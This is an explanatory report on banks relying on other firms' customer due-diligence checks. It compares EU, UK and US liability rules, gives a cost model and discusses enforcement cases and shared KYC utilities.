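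The time limit covers the basic information as well as the supporting documents. Read literally, it would let the Paris bank wait several days for the names of the customer's owners. The 2005 directive required the relied-on firm to make this information available immediately, and the international standard, the FATF's Recommendation 17, still requires the relying bank to obtain it immediately. The Regulation's text is therefore looser than Recommendation 17 on this point, though it is stricter in requiring a written agreement and a fixed deadline for documents.

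Guidelines may close that gap. The European Union's *Article 50 Guidelines on reliance on other obliged entities* (2024) requires AMLA to issue them by 10 July 2027, the day the Regulation starts to apply. They must cover the conditions under which a firm may rely on another firm's customer checks, including checks done remotely; each firm's role and responsibility; and how supervisors should approach such arrangements.

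AMLA published a draft on 26 November 2026, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarised in *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026). The draft restores the distinction between identification information and supporting documents that Article 49 blurs. The relying firm should have immediate access to the necessary information and should get the documents promptly on request, within five working days at the latest. Like Recommendation 17, the draft allows reliance for the initial checks but not for ongoing monitoring.

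The relying firm would have to assess the arrangement before entering into it and document that assessment. It would also have to make sure that the information it receives is sufficient for its own obligations, and take additional measures where the risk warrants them. For the Paris bank, a note of the Singapore bank's licence number would hardly be enough. The file should also explain why the Paris bank thought the Singapore bank's checks were equivalent, so that a supervisor could review those reasons later.

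The bank must first classify the arrangement. The draft covers outsourcing, reliance, and tools such as databases and screening software that a firm uses while doing the checks itself. A wrong classification could affect notification, since a firm would aim to notify its supervisor of outsourcing 28 working days before it begins. Firms would also keep a record of their providers, the types of arrangement and the tasks each one covers.

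According to Arthur Cox, AMLA stresses that reliance is voluntary but encourages its appropriate use so that firms do not repeat one another's checks. That encouragement may have limited effect on foreign checks. A bank that receives many customers from the same Singapore bank can document one assessment and use it for all of them. If it expects only one, assessing the Singapore bank, its supervisor and the country could easily cost more than checking the customer directly.

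Comments on the draft close on 26 February 2027, after a public hearing on 10 February. Final guidelines are expected in the second quarter, which would leave firms between a few days and a little over three months before the Regulation applies. AMLA has not yet decided when the guidelines will take effect and is asking how long firms need to adapt existing arrangements.

### A good law and a supervisor who rarely visits

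These rules are hardest to apply to a country that is on no list and has copied EU law almost word for word but barely enforces it. Suppose such a country has 60 banks and a supervisor that inspects two of them a year, so each bank can expect an inspection about once every 30 years. The supervisor does little else to check compliance. If one of these banks offers the Paris bank its file on a local company, the Paris bank must decide whether EU law allows it to rely on that file.

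Read literally, the 2005 directive could have allowed a firm to rely on customer checks made in a foreign country that did not supervise compliance with its rules. The clause on reliance required the country to impose equivalent requirements but did not mention supervision. Another article of the same directive did. It allowed a firm to make lighter checks on a customer that was itself a foreign bank only if the bank's country both imposed equivalent requirements and supervised compliance with them. A Paris bank could therefore have been barred from treating a foreign bank as a low-risk customer, yet free to rely on that bank's checks of someone else. Against this reading, one could argue that the directive's own requirements included effective monitoring by the authorities, so a country without it did not have equivalent requirements. In practice, the gap mattered less where national law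 restricted firms to a fixed list of countries and the unsupervised country was not on it.

The new wording is clearer on this point. Article 48 requires that an authority supervise the relied-on firm's compliance in a manner consistent with EU rules. A statute that only gives the supervisor the power to inspect would not meet this condition, which concerns how supervision is carried out. A good supervisor may reasonably visit its riskiest banks often and a small savings bank seldom. But an authority that visits all 60 banks once a generation, and does little in between, is not supervising them in a way that resembles the EU's system. The Paris bank should therefore refuse to rely on the file and do its own check of the company.

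It is less certain that the bank would refuse. No public authority has to decide the question before the bank acts. The bank will easily find the statute, probably in English, and will see that the country is not on the Commission's list. The number of inspections may be published only in an FATF evaluation that is several years old, or not at all. The bank also wants the customer. EBA, ESMA and EIOPA identified these weaknesses in 2012 when firms had to judge equivalence themselves, and the Regulation has given that task to every relying firm in the EU. The duty to document the assessment should help, because a compliance officer would have to write down what evidence of supervision she had found, but it doesn't make unpublished evidence available to her.

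The condition is weaker still if the foreign bank and the Paris bank belong to the same group. Where the parent company is outside the EU, Article 48(3) accepts group-level supervision by the parent's home authority under that country's own rules, without repeating the requirement that this supervision be consistent with EU rules. If the foreign bank were the Paris bank's parent, the group's policies would still have to meet the Regulation or equivalent rules, and the supervisor would still have to oversee their effective implementation. But the text gives the Paris bank more room to argue that the foreign supervisor does so under local law than it would have if the two banks were unrelated.

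Leaving the judgement to firms still has advantages. A firm can assess the bank it deals with, which may be much better than its country's average, and can stop relying on that bank the day after a scandal. A public list of approved countries is slow to change and exposed to diplomatic pressure, as the disputes over the high-risk list suggest. The drawback is that hundreds of banks must each study the same foreign supervisor, and those with small compliance departments will do it badly or not at all.

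The EU does assess foreign supervisors centrally for rules on the financial soundness of banks. The Commission decides whether a foreign system is equivalent, and the European Commission (2017) describes such a decision as covering a country's regulation, supervision and enforcement. The EBA (2025), the EU's banking authority, counts 26 jurisdictions outside the EU that have passed, and it continues to monitor their enforcement practices. It might therefore notice a country with good statutes but only two inspections a year. However, the findings go to the EU institutions in a confidential report, so the Paris bank could not use them even if they covered customer checks.

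AMLA could supply some of the missing information without a new law. Article 48(2) already requires firms to consider relevant information from AMLA when they rely on a firm outside the EU. If AMLA published what it knew about how often foreign supervisors inspect firms and what they do when they find a breach, the Paris bank would have to consider it and could no longer cite only the foreign country's written law.

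## Who is liable when a relied-on check was wrong

Under the FATF's Recommendation 17 and EU law, a bank that relies on another firm's customer checks keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them. British law has the same rule. American regulators do not hold a bank responsible for another institution's failed identity check if the bank relied on it reasonably, but they allow reliance only on institutions under federal supervision. The liability rule affects how carefully a bank chooses whose checks to use, and whether it uses anyone else's at all.

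### What the Paris bank is responsible for

Suppose a smuggler owns a holding company that owns 40 per cent of the Singapore company that makes navigation instruments. The Singapore bank never checked who owned the holding company, so its file names only the two founders as beneficial owners. The Paris bank relied on that file and doesn't know about the smuggler.

The Paris bank has broken the law. It is responsible to its French supervisor for whether the checks on this customer's identity, owners and purpose met the legal standard, and they did not, because nobody took reasonable measures to find the third owner. The bank is responsible even though the mistake happened in Singapore and its Paris staff could not have seen it. Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), which reprints a Basel Committee annex, notes that a relying bank may be exempt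 from making its own checks at the start of a relationship. That exemption does not remove the Paris bank's responsibility for the checks it relied on.

This responsibility covers only the Paris bank's own customers. The Singapore bank must answer to its supervisor in Singapore for its poor check of the instrument maker, which is its customer too, and for any checks it neglected on other companies. Each bank keeps its own duty and its own supervisor, even though only one carried out the check.

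The Paris bank also does not guarantee that its customer is honest. Suppose the Singapore bank had checked who owned the holding company and received a forged but convincing register extract. The file would still be wrong, but the Paris bank could argue that the checks met the legal standard. American regulators accept this argument for identity documents. In the explanation published with their 2003 identification rule, the U.S. Treasury and the banking agencies said that a bank need not establish whether a passport or driving licence was validly issued, though it must take account of obvious signs of fraud.

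### The breach, the crime and the bill

A supervisor can penalise a failure to check a customer even if no criminal money reached the account. *Financial Markets Authority v CLSA Premium NZ Ltd*, a New Zealand judgment that did not involve reliance, lists failure to conduct customer due diligence as a civil breach separate from failure to report suspicious transactions. The regulator sought NZ$1.2 million for that breach and three others combined, while the company argued for NZ$420,000. They disagreed mainly about how serious the breaches were and how much they overlapped.

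If the smuggler moves €6 million through the Paris account, a prosecutor may ask whether the bank itself committed money laundering. That usually depends on what the bank did with the money and what it knew or should have known. In Australia, according to Lexology's *Anti-Money Laundering 2026* (2026), the prosecution must show that a person dealt with money and believed it to be the proceeds of crime, or was reckless or negligent about whether it was. A bank does not commit money laundering merely because a file from Singapore was wrong. But if its staff accepted a file whose ownership page was blank, they would find it harder to deny negligence.

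The Paris bank may also want the Singapore bank to pay for the damage. Neither Recommendation 17 nor Articles 48 and 49 of the EU Regulation entitle it to compensation. The written agreement that EU law requires must set out how the Paris bank will get information and documents, but it need not cover compensation. To be sure of a claim, the Paris bank needs to negotiate a promise that the checks meet a stated standard and an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if they don't.

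With an indemnity from the Singapore bank, the Paris bank could claim the cost of redoing the files, its lawyers' fees and perhaps money it lost to fraud. It may not be able to recover a fine, because a court could refuse to let a bank pass on the punishment for its own breach. The French supervisor is not a party to the contract, so it can fine the Paris bank whether or not the Singapore bank pays.

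### The British rule

Under regulation 39 of the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a firm that relies on another's customer checks "remains liable for any failure to apply such measures". This is clearer than the FATF's reference to "ultimate" responsibility, which could suggest that somebody else is responsible first. The firm is also liable if it outsources the checks.

A British firm can rely on a foreign firm's customer checks if the foreign firm is subject to requirements and supervision equivalent to those under the EU's 2015 directive. An amendment in force since 30 June 2026 limits the outright ban on such reliance to firms in countries on the FATF's "call for action" list, better known as the black list. A London bank could now rely on a Nairobi bank that passed both equivalence tests, while a Paris bank could not, because Kenya is on the EU's high-risk list. The London bank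 would bear the risk if the Nairobi bank's checks were poor.

Regulation 39 also relaxes the rules for groups, but only the requirements to obtain information immediately and arrange for copies. The relying company is still liable if its sister company failed to check the customer.

HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, supervises some British businesses for money laundering. *Reliance arrangements*, a page of its manual for inspectors, gives the example of an estate agent selling a property for a company. The company's conveyancer (the lawyer handling the transfer) says he has checked the company's beneficial owners, so the estate agent does no further checks. This does not count as reliance, because the conveyancer never agreed to supply his checks. The estate agent has failed to carry out customer due diligence, even if the conveyancer's work was excellent.

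An art dealer in another example says it "relies" on an online platform that compares customers' details with public records. The platform is an unsupervised contractor, so this is outsourcing, and the dealer is liable for any failings. In the example that does qualify as reliance, two companies in the same group have agreed that one will check their joint clients. The relying company sends the inspector copies of the records the day after his visit, and he finds the checks satisfactory.

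The manual adds that reliance does not cover the enhanced checks required for high-risk customers. A firm that finds a reason for concern must therefore do those checks itself.

Dale Trahms, a risk manager at the Law Society of Scotland, told solicitors not to rely on others' checks by default. Trahms (2025) pointed out in *AML Spotlight* that failures in customer due diligence can carry criminal liability, which gives a practice a strong incentive to make its own checks.

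### The American safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets certain conditions. The American one concerns the Customer Identification Program (CIP) that every US bank must have. According to eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, which gives the text in force in July 2026, a bank may rely on another financial institution for any part of this program if they share the customer and meet three conditions:

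- The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution is subject to the US rule on anti-money-laundering programs, and a federal functional regulator regulates it. These regulators are the federal agencies that oversee banks, credit unions, and securities and futures firms.
- The other institution signs a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program and will perform the agreed parts of the bank's CIP.

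The regulation doesn't cover mistakes by the other institution. The safe harbour appears in the 2003 explanation, where the U.S. Treasury and the agencies say that the bank "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure. To qualify, the bank must be able to show that its reliance was reasonable and that it obtained the contract and certifications. If any condition is not met, the bank is "solely responsible" for the checks. The protection thus rests on the regulators' published interpretation, which they could change more easily than the regulation itself.

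The *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, a set of answers from FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crimes bureau) and the banking agencies, discusses a bank that issues credit cards through a partner bank. If the partner checks cardholders as the issuer's agent, the issuer is responsible for the partner's mistakes. The issuer may instead rely on the partner's checks and be protected, provided the cardholders are customers of both banks and the other conditions hold. Liability differs even though the partner's staff might look at the same passports in both cases. This difference is defensible because a bank can give orders to its agent but not to an independent institution.

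The safe harbour is fairly narrow. It covers the customer identification program (CIP), under which a bank establishes a customer's identity, keeps records, notifies the customer and checks names against any designated terrorist list. The bank still has to report suspicious activity and comply with sanctions.

The US reliance provision excludes institutions that operate only abroad. A bank with offices only in Singapore, for example, has no federal functional regulator and is not subject to the US rule on anti-money-laundering programs, so an American bank cannot use the provision to rely on its checks, however good they are. But the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act Examination Procedures for Customer Identification Programs* (2004) lists US branches of foreign banks among the institutions that the customer identification rule covers. If a Singapore bank had a New York branch, an American bank could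 therefore rely on that branch, provided that the customer also had a relationship there and the branch met the other conditions.

Some American banks fail the test too. FinCEN's *Customer Identification Programs, Anti-Money Laundering Programs, and Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Banks* (2020) extended several duties to banks that lack a federal functional regulator. These banks must now identify their customers much as other banks do, but other banks still cannot rely on their checks. A bank's affiliates must meet the same conditions as unrelated institutions, which would normally exclude an American bank's subsidiary in Singapore.

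An American bank may still appoint a foreign firm as its agent, but it is then responsible for the agent's mistakes. So if the identity check happens abroad, the bank that opens the account is responsible under American law, as it is under French and British law. The safe harbour relieves the bank of this responsibility only for checks by institutions that American regulators supervise.

The safe harbour is hard to reconcile with Recommendation 17, even for domestic checks. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) nevertheless rated the country "largely compliant" with that Recommendation, the second-highest of four grades. The grade covers all the conditions for reliance together, so it does not show that FATF endorsed the safe harbour.

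### When relying pays

A bank that may rely on another firm's check still has to decide whether it is worth doing. Let *c* be the cost of the bank's own check and *r* the cost of relying, including any work to assess the other firm. A share *q* of applicants are people or companies the bank should refuse. The bank's own check would miss a share *m₁* of these, and the other firm's check a share *m₂*. Each miss costs the bank *L* on average. The expected cost per applicant is then:

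own check: c + q × m₁ × L

relying: r + q × m₂ × L

Relying is cheaper when the saving on the check exceeds the additional expected loss:

c − r > q(m₂ − m₁)L

The figures in this example are invented. A bank's own check costs $200 per applicant, and relying on another firm's check costs $40. One applicant in a thousand should be refused. The bank would miss 10 per cent of these, and the other firm would miss 30 per cent. If each miss costs the bank $500,000, relying saves $160 per applicant and adds $100 in expected losses, so the bank relies on the other firm. If each miss costs $2 million, relying adds $400 in expected losses, so the bank makes its own check. The two options cost the same when *L*, the cost of each miss, is $800,000.

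A safe harbour lowers *L*, the bank's loss from a miss, but only if the bank relied on another firm's check. Suppose the safe harbour removes penalties that make up three-quarters of *L*, and the rest is damage to the bank's reputation and the cost of dealing with the customer. The expected costs per applicant are then as follows.

| | L = $500,000 | L = $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Own check | $250 | $400 |
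| Relying, with full responsibility | $190 | $640 |
| Relying, with a safe harbour | $77.50 | $190 |

At a penalty of $2 million per miss, the safe harbour makes the bank switch from its own check to another firm's, even though the other firm's check misses three times as many bad customers. The bank would switch even if relying cost as much as checking the customer itself, because it would face the full penalty for its own mistakes but not for the other firm's.

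The value of *L* depends on supervision as well as on the size of penalties. If a discovered miss costs the bank $5 million and the supervisor discovers one in ten, the average loss per miss is $500,000. If the supervisor discovers four in ten, the average is $2 million. A strict rule on responsibility therefore has little effect if nobody enforces it, and a supervisor could discourage reliance on poor checks by inspecting more often, without any change in the law.

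The formula also understates the value of the Paris bank's own check because it treats the two checks as alternatives. A relying bank's customers have usually already passed the other firm's check. Suppose 100,000 people apply to the Singapore bank and 100 of them should be refused. It catches 70, and the other 30 later apply in Paris with clean files, along with all the honest customers. If the Paris bank relies on the Singapore check, it accepts all 30. Its own check would catch 27 of them if its mistakes were unrelated to the Singapore bank's. On these figures, relying costs the Paris bank more than it saves when *L* exceeds about $590,000, rather than $800,000. The second check is worth less if the same forged passport would deceive both banks.

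The other firm's file may also be less reliable than its procedures suggest. Trahms warns that a client may have moved or gained new owners since the check. A bank may have reported the client as suspicious, and it is unlikely to share that report with a solicitor relying on its check.

### How much care each firm takes

A relying bank can reduce these risks by inspecting samples of the other firm's files. Suppose inspections cost $100 per customer and cut the share of misses from 30 to 20 per cent. If the bank has full responsibility, at $2 million per miss, inspections save $200 per customer, so a bank that relied would find them worthwhile. Its own check would still be cheaper, at $400 in all against $540 for relying with inspections. Under the safe harbour, inspections save only $50 per customer, so the bank would skip them.

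That changes if the inspections are a condition of protection. The American safe harbour covers only reasonable reliance. If regulators decided that this included sampling, a bank that skipped it would lose the protection. Its expected cost would rise to $640, against $240 for a bank that paid for the inspections and kept its protection, so it would inspect. The care a bank takes under a safe harbour therefore depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. For checks that predate the CIP rule, FinCEN and the agencies suggest reviewing the other institution's procedures as one way to show that reliance was reasonable. If a licence and a signed certificate were enough, a bank would have little financial reason to do more.

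Guidance issued in October 2026 by AUSTRAC, the Australian supervisor, includes a fictional example of what more careful reliance could look like. A firm called Luna relies on a firm called Eclipse and asks for samples of its files every fortnight. Eclipse has promised to send them within 24 hours, but most take several days and at least two never arrive. Luna investigates and finds that Eclipse did not properly check its corporate customers and has lost records for five individuals. Luna immediately stops relying on Eclipse and starts repairing the files of the customers it has already accepted.

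In another example, an Australian firm, Maroona, relies on a foreign one, Tallow. Before the arrangement begins, Maroona reads the FATF's latest evaluation of Tallow's country, Tallow's policies and a recent audit. Maroona later learns from a news subscription that Tallow's regulator has fined Tallow for past breaches, and suspends the arrangement. It then finds that the last breach was three years ago and that Tallow has since improved its checks. Maroona resumes reliance for new customers only and reviews the arrangement every three months. All this work is part of *r*, so the $40 in the calculation could easily be too low for a foreign firm that sends only a few customers.

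The relied-on firm's incentives are weaker. It must answer to its supervisor for its own customers, but a mistake costs it no more when a bank in Paris has relied on the same file. An indemnity of $2 million per miss would change this. The Singapore bank would then expect to pay $600 for each customer it passed on, and would have to charge at least that much to break even, which is three times what the Paris bank's own check costs. But it could cut the expected payment by $400 per customer by reducing its misses from 30 to 10 per cent. If the improvement cost less than $400 per customer, both banks could gain from it.

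The Paris bank has a strong reason to ask for such an indemnity if it bears full responsibility. Under a safe harbour it has much less to recover, so the Singapore bank is less likely to have to pay for its mistakes.

### The case for each rule

The strict rule holds the firm that gains the customer liable for accepting a bad check. Without it, a bank could seek out partners that approve almost everyone and then blame them when something went wrong. The rule also ensures that the supervisor has a firm it can penalise. If a bank in Paris relies on a bad check by a bank that operates only in Singapore, France can penalise the Paris bank even though it cannot easily penalise the one in Singapore.

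One objection is that the relying firm may be punished for a mistake it had no practical way to discover. AUSTRAC describes a firm, Worcester, that accepts a small group of customers by relying on another firm's checks. Worcester first reads the policies of that firm, Centenary, and an independent evaluation, and finds nothing wrong. Three months later, police report that one of the customers has used a false name. Centenary then discovers that it never verified this customer, a lapse that no review of its general procedures would have revealed.

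Under the British rule, a firm in Worcester's position would be liable for the failed check. Defenders of the rule can reply that the firm could have asked for a copy of the customer's identity document before opening the account. When setting a penalty, a supervisor can also consider how careful the firm was, which brings the strict British rule somewhat closer to the American one. But the firm cannot be sure of leniency, so a cautious compliance officer may prefer to repeat every check.

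The safe harbour exists so that institutions need not repeat each other's customer checks. During the American consultation, banks and others complained that a customer with a credit card, a mortgage and a brokerage account at three affiliates would have to go through much the same identification three times. If a bank stayed fully liable when an affiliate's check was wrong, relying on that check might not save enough to justify the risk. The safe harbour also reduces the liability of a bank that cannot control how the other institution works.

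However, the safe harbour can leave nobody answerable to a regulator when another institution's check of the relying bank's customer was wrong. The 2003 explanation relieves the bank of responsibility without stating that the other institution takes it on. Regulators address this by supervising both institutions. The other institution has its own duty to identify the customer, and a federal agency can penalise it for neglecting that duty. The agencies also said they expected to share information about whether institutions met the conditions for reliance.

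That answer is reasonable within one country, but it fails if the French supervisor excuses the Paris bank and has no power over the Singapore bank. Only Singapore's supervisor could then penalise the bad check, and it might give little priority to a mistake that mainly caused harm in France. A country that wanted to extend a safe harbour to foreign checks would therefore need a dependable commitment from the foreign supervisor to investigate and penalise such mistakes.

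## How reliance has worked in banking

Most countries that the FATF has evaluated have adequate laws on reliance. Public figures on how often banks use those laws are scarce, so the evidence comes from interviews, enforcement cases and attempts to share customer checks in other ways. This evidence suggests that banks hesitate to depend on an outside firm's checks, partly because they remain liable and partly because they need most of the customer's file anyway. They are much more willing to rely on companies in their own group.

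### What a good rating is worth

The FATF and its regional bodies had evaluated 120 jurisdictions by the end of 2021. On Recommendation 17, the rule on reliance, 28 per cent of them were compliant and 54 per cent largely compliant, meaning their laws had only minor shortcomings. Another 14 per cent were partially compliant and 5 per cent not compliant, according to the FATF (2022). Countries did about as well on the basic duty to check customers, where 81 per cent earned one of the top two grades.

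Each country gets a single grade for all the conditions of Recommendation 17, so these totals do not show which condition assessors most often find missing. The individual country reports explain the grades. FATF tells readers of *Consolidated assessment ratings*, its web page of current grades, to use those reports alongside it.

In its January 2025 table, the FATF (2025) marked Recommendation 17 "not applicable" for 10 of the 94 jurisdictions alphabetically between Albania and Lebanon, including Japan, Israel, Chile and Colombia. This is usually because national law does not let financial institutions rely on third parties. Of the other 84, 71 were compliant or largely compliant.

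A bank in Paris that wants to rely on a bank in Sofia should not put much weight on Bulgaria's grade for Recommendation 17. That grade concerns the rules Bulgarian banks must follow when they rely on someone else. The Paris bank needs to know how good the Sofia bank's own checks are, so it should look at Bulgaria's law on customer checks and at how well Bulgaria supervises its banks. The grades for four countries in January 2025 show how far apart these can be:

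| | Law on reliance | Law on customer checks | Supervision in practice | Prevention in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Compliant | Largely compliant | Moderate | Moderate |
| Bulgaria | Compliant | Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate |
| Denmark | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Low | Low |
| Kenya | Partially compliant | Compliant | Low | Low |

Bulgaria had the top grade for reliance, although its law on customer checks was only partially compliant. Kenya had a good law on customer checks but a lower grade for reliance. Its law could give a Paris bank little assurance, because the FATF's regional body found that supervision in Kenya had low effectiveness.

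Denmark's grades also show that a country can improve its rating without a new review of its banks. Its law on reliance was graded partially compliant in August 2017 and largely compliant by November 2018. The two grades for practice still date from 2017, because the follow-up reports changed only the grades for legal texts.

Reliance depends heavily on supervision, where practice also falls far short of the law. In the 2022 figures, 68 per cent of jurisdictions had compliant or largely compliant rules for supervising financial institutions, but only 10 per cent had effective supervision. The 10 per cent figure also covers supervision of lawyers, accountants and other non-financial businesses, which is generally worse. But even among financial supervisors, only 17 per cent in a sample of 59 country reports had largely put into practice a risk-based approach, which concentrates on the riskiest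 firms.

The FATF gives one effectiveness grade for all the preventive measures that banks and other firms take, from customer checks to suspicious transaction reports, with no separate grade for reliance. 97 per cent of jurisdictions were graded low or moderate. A country could earn a low grade because its estate agents report no suspicious transactions, even if its banks take great care when relying on one another's customer checks.

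### Complaints from compliance officers

For *The correlation of Financial Action Task Force recommendations*, Sultan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 compliance officers from financial institutions and their regulators about using third parties and financial technology for customer checks. They found that Recommendation 17 is restrictive, contradictory and time-consuming, and that it "seriously lacks standardisation". They also concluded that the rule makes it harder to open accounts online or across borders, and to bring people without bank accounts into the financial system.

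The complaint about technology is understandable, because the FATF's Recommendation 17 uses supervision as a sign of quality and excludes unsupervised companies however accurate their checks are. Suppose a software company can compare a customer's face with the photo on her passport chip more accurately than a bank clerk can. If no authority supervises the company's anti-money-laundering work, a bank still can't rely on its result under the rule. The bank has to manage the company as a contractor or use the software as a tool within its own check.

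This isn't necessarily a fault in the rule, because someone has to notice when the software starts to make mistakes, and if no supervisor does, the bank must. The complaint about standardisation seems stronger, because a bank that receives files from ten foreign banks may have to learn ten ways of recording who owns a company and ask each bank for something different.

Sultan and colleagues recommend that the FATF reconsider Recommendation 17 together with its rules on new technologies (Recommendation 15) and customer checks. Their interviews are a reasonable guide to what frustrates practitioners, but the opinions of 25 people can't show what share of banks use reliance, how often it fails, or how good the resulting customer files are. Compliance officers also have an interest in lighter rules, because they do the work and the public bears most of the harm from laundered money. The regulators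 in the sample may have offset this bias slightly.

### The clients the Solo Group introduced

Supervisors publish their findings when checks fail, so readers cannot tell from enforcement decisions how often reliance works well. The decisions can still show what goes wrong when a firm trusts the wrong source.

The closest cases involve British brokers who took on clients from four firms known as the Solo Group between 2013 and 2015. Most of the clients were offshore companies, registered in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Malaysia, and some were individual American pension plans. On paper, the clients bought and sold huge quantities of Danish and Belgian shares in a circular pattern that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considered highly suggestive of financial crime.

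The trades seem to have supported claims for withholding tax refunds. The Solo Group claimed £899.27 million from Denmark and £188 million from Belgium in 2014 and 2015, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA fines broker £289,000 for financial crime failures*. Denmark paid about £846 million and Belgium about £42 million.

One of the brokers, Sunrise, dealt with the Solo business from February to November 2015. The FCA (2021) found that Sunrise had inadequate systems to detect fraudulent trading and money laundering, and had not applied its own policies with due skill, care and diligence. According to a summary of the findings by the law firm Willkie (2021), Sunrise took on 142 Solo clients without adequate customer due diligence.

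Sunrise also missed warnings unrelated to customers' identities. It carried out one trade at nearly twice the market price of the shares, and it accepted money from a company in the United Arab Emirates to settle debts that Solo clients owed it. The FCA fined it £642,000, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA fines broker £642,000 for "serious financial crime control failings"*.

A second broker, Mako, handled purported trades worth about £68.6 billion in Danish shares and £23.6 billion in Belgian ones. It earned about £1.45 million in commission, or roughly 1.6 pence for every £1,000 traded. The FCA (2025) found the same two breaches at Mako as at Sunrise. It fined Mako £1,662,700 in the last of its eight cases on such trading (CMS, *FCA: Final Notice*). The fine came almost ten years after the conduct ended.

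The FCA penalised Sunrise and Mako for breaching its general principles on systems and on skill and care, which apply whether or not a broker has agreed to rely on another firm's checks. The penalties therefore don't show that these were cases of reliance, although they resemble it, since the Solo firms were authorised and Recommendation 17 covers business that one firm introduces to another. A broker that assumed Solo had checked its clients, without an agreement to rely on those checks, would legally have made no check, like the estate agent in the British tax authority's example who trusted the conveyancer. Even with a valid reliance agreement, the broker would still have been liable for the failed checks.

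The cases are still useful because a relying firm is supposed to look for authorisation, among other things, and the Solo firms were authorised. They also had a strong interest in getting their clients accepted. A bank that has checked a customer for its own purposes would normally suffer if the customer turned out to be a criminal, whereas an introducer that earns money from the customer's transactions may gain from a bad check, at least until someone finds out.

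Bad customers from an introducer are also likely to arrive in groups. The calculation in the previous section assumed that one applicant in a thousand should be refused. At that rate, a batch of 142 would most probably contain none. But the Solo clients shared an introducer and a pattern of trading, so if one was suspect, many of the others probably were too. This makes a bad introducer more expensive than a few unlucky mistakes, but also easier to detect. A broker that properly examined even five of the 142 files would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

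The fines were much smaller than the losses. Another broker, Arian, admitted its breaches but challenged the FCA's proposed penalty of £744,745. The Upper Tribunal agreed that the misconduct was serious, but cut the fine to £288,962.53 because it thought certain fees Arian had paid should be deducted from the benefit used in the calculation. The penalty therefore depended partly on what Arian had earned, while the Danish treasury bore most of the loss. A broker expecting such a penalty would have less reason to check its clients than the size of the tax claims suggests.

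### Standard Chartered's branches in the Emirates

In April 2019 the FCA fined Standard Chartered £102,163,200, which was then its second-largest penalty for weak controls against money laundering. The regulator found serious and sustained shortcomings in customer checks and monitoring in two areas the bank had itself identified as higher-risk, its correspondent banking business in the United Kingdom and its branches in the United Arab Emirates.

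This was not reliance either. In correspondent banking, the customer is the foreign bank, and Standard Chartered had to make its own checks on it. The Emirati branches were part of Standard Chartered, not a separate firm whose checks it could have relied on. British rules required branches outside the European Economic Area to apply measures at least equivalent to those at home, especially for customer checks and records. Taylor Wessing's *FCA imposes AML fine on Standard Chartered Bank* (2019) reports that the branches consistently failed to do so.

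Recommendation 17's exception for financial groups assumes that a parent can impose its standards on every office. Standard Chartered had more legal power over its branches in Dubai than any bank has over an unrelated firm there, but the branches' standards were still inadequate. A supervisor that allows group reliance therefore needs both the group's manual and evidence of what the foreign offices do, such as a sample of their customer files.

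### Attempts to share the file itself

Some banks have tried to avoid repeated checks by setting up a shared service, called a utility, that collects a customer's documents once and supplies them to every bank that needs them. The utility has no banking relationship with the customer, and each member bank still decides whether to accept the customer, so the utility is closer to a contractor or a database than to a firm whose checks a bank relies on. But the expected saving is much the same as with reliance.

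The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with HSBC, OCBC and Mitsubishi UFJ on a prototype utility that ran from February to May 2017. The consultancy KPMG, which helped build it, reported that the prototype passed MAS's tests and could save an estimated 25 to 50 per cent of costs by reducing duplication.

MAS nevertheless stopped the wider project in November 2018. Its managing director, Ravi Menon, said the proposed solution would have cost more than the banks would save (The Edge Markets, *MAS aborts shared 'know your customer' project*). The prototype had shown that the technology worked, but could not establish the cost of a system that would satisfy the whole industry.

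The Association of Banks in Singapore learned from the failed project that the participants wanted such different things that the work became longer and more complicated than expected, according to Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders' "widely divergent" needs were a challenge for halted KYC project*. The participants still regarded customer checks as a problem for the whole industry, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the failure.

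Banks' different needs could use up the savings. Suppose one bank wants the names of everyone who owns more than 25 per cent of a company, another uses a threshold of 10 per cent, and a private bank also wants to know how the owners became rich. If the utility collects everything for every customer, many customers will answer questions that their own bank would never have asked. If it prepares a different file for each bank, it does much the same work as the banks did before, and there is an additional organisation to pay for.

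Six large Nordic banks tried to solve this problem by agreeing on a common standard. Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank founded a joint company, later named Invidem, in 2019 after the European Commission cleared the plan. Invidem was to start with large and medium-sized companies based in the Nordic region, according to Swedbank's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019). It collected information from company registers, stock exchanges and the customers themselves, verified it and sold it to banks. BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage* reports that Invidem compared itself to a clearing house.

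Progress was slow even with a common standard and six large owners. The founders planned to launch the service commercially in 2020, then in the first half of 2021, and it started in September 2021. Its first client from outside the founding banks, a Swedish fund manager with nine funds, followed in 2022, according to The Paypers' *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*. A utility has to spread its fixed costs over many users, so a long wait for outside clients is a serious problem.

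Invidem sold what it called generic customer information, the part that every bank needs. Each bank would therefore still have to ask a corporate customer what it wanted from the bank. The generic information is also the easiest to obtain without a utility, since much of it comes from public registers.

In April 2024, MAS and six banks later launched Cosmic, a platform on which the banks can voluntarily exchange information about suspicious customers. New legislation gave them a legal basis for this, as Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* explains. Unlike the abandoned utility, Cosmic gives a bank information it can't expect to get from the customer, such as another bank's suspicion that he has committed fraud.

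### Why banks don't rely more

Liability is the obvious explanation for why banks don't rely more on other firms' checks, since a bank can't be sure how many of another firm's mistakes it will have to pay for. The Scottish solicitors' risk manager cited liability when he advised against relying by default. It may also partly explain the complaints that Sultan and colleagues collected, since a liable bank has to investigate the other firm first, which takes time. If this explanation is right, a safe harbour like the American one should lead to much more reliance.

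The other explanation is that reliance saves little work. The relying bank still has to obtain the customer's details and do the screening and monitoring itself, so it mainly avoids having to collect and verify documents at the start.

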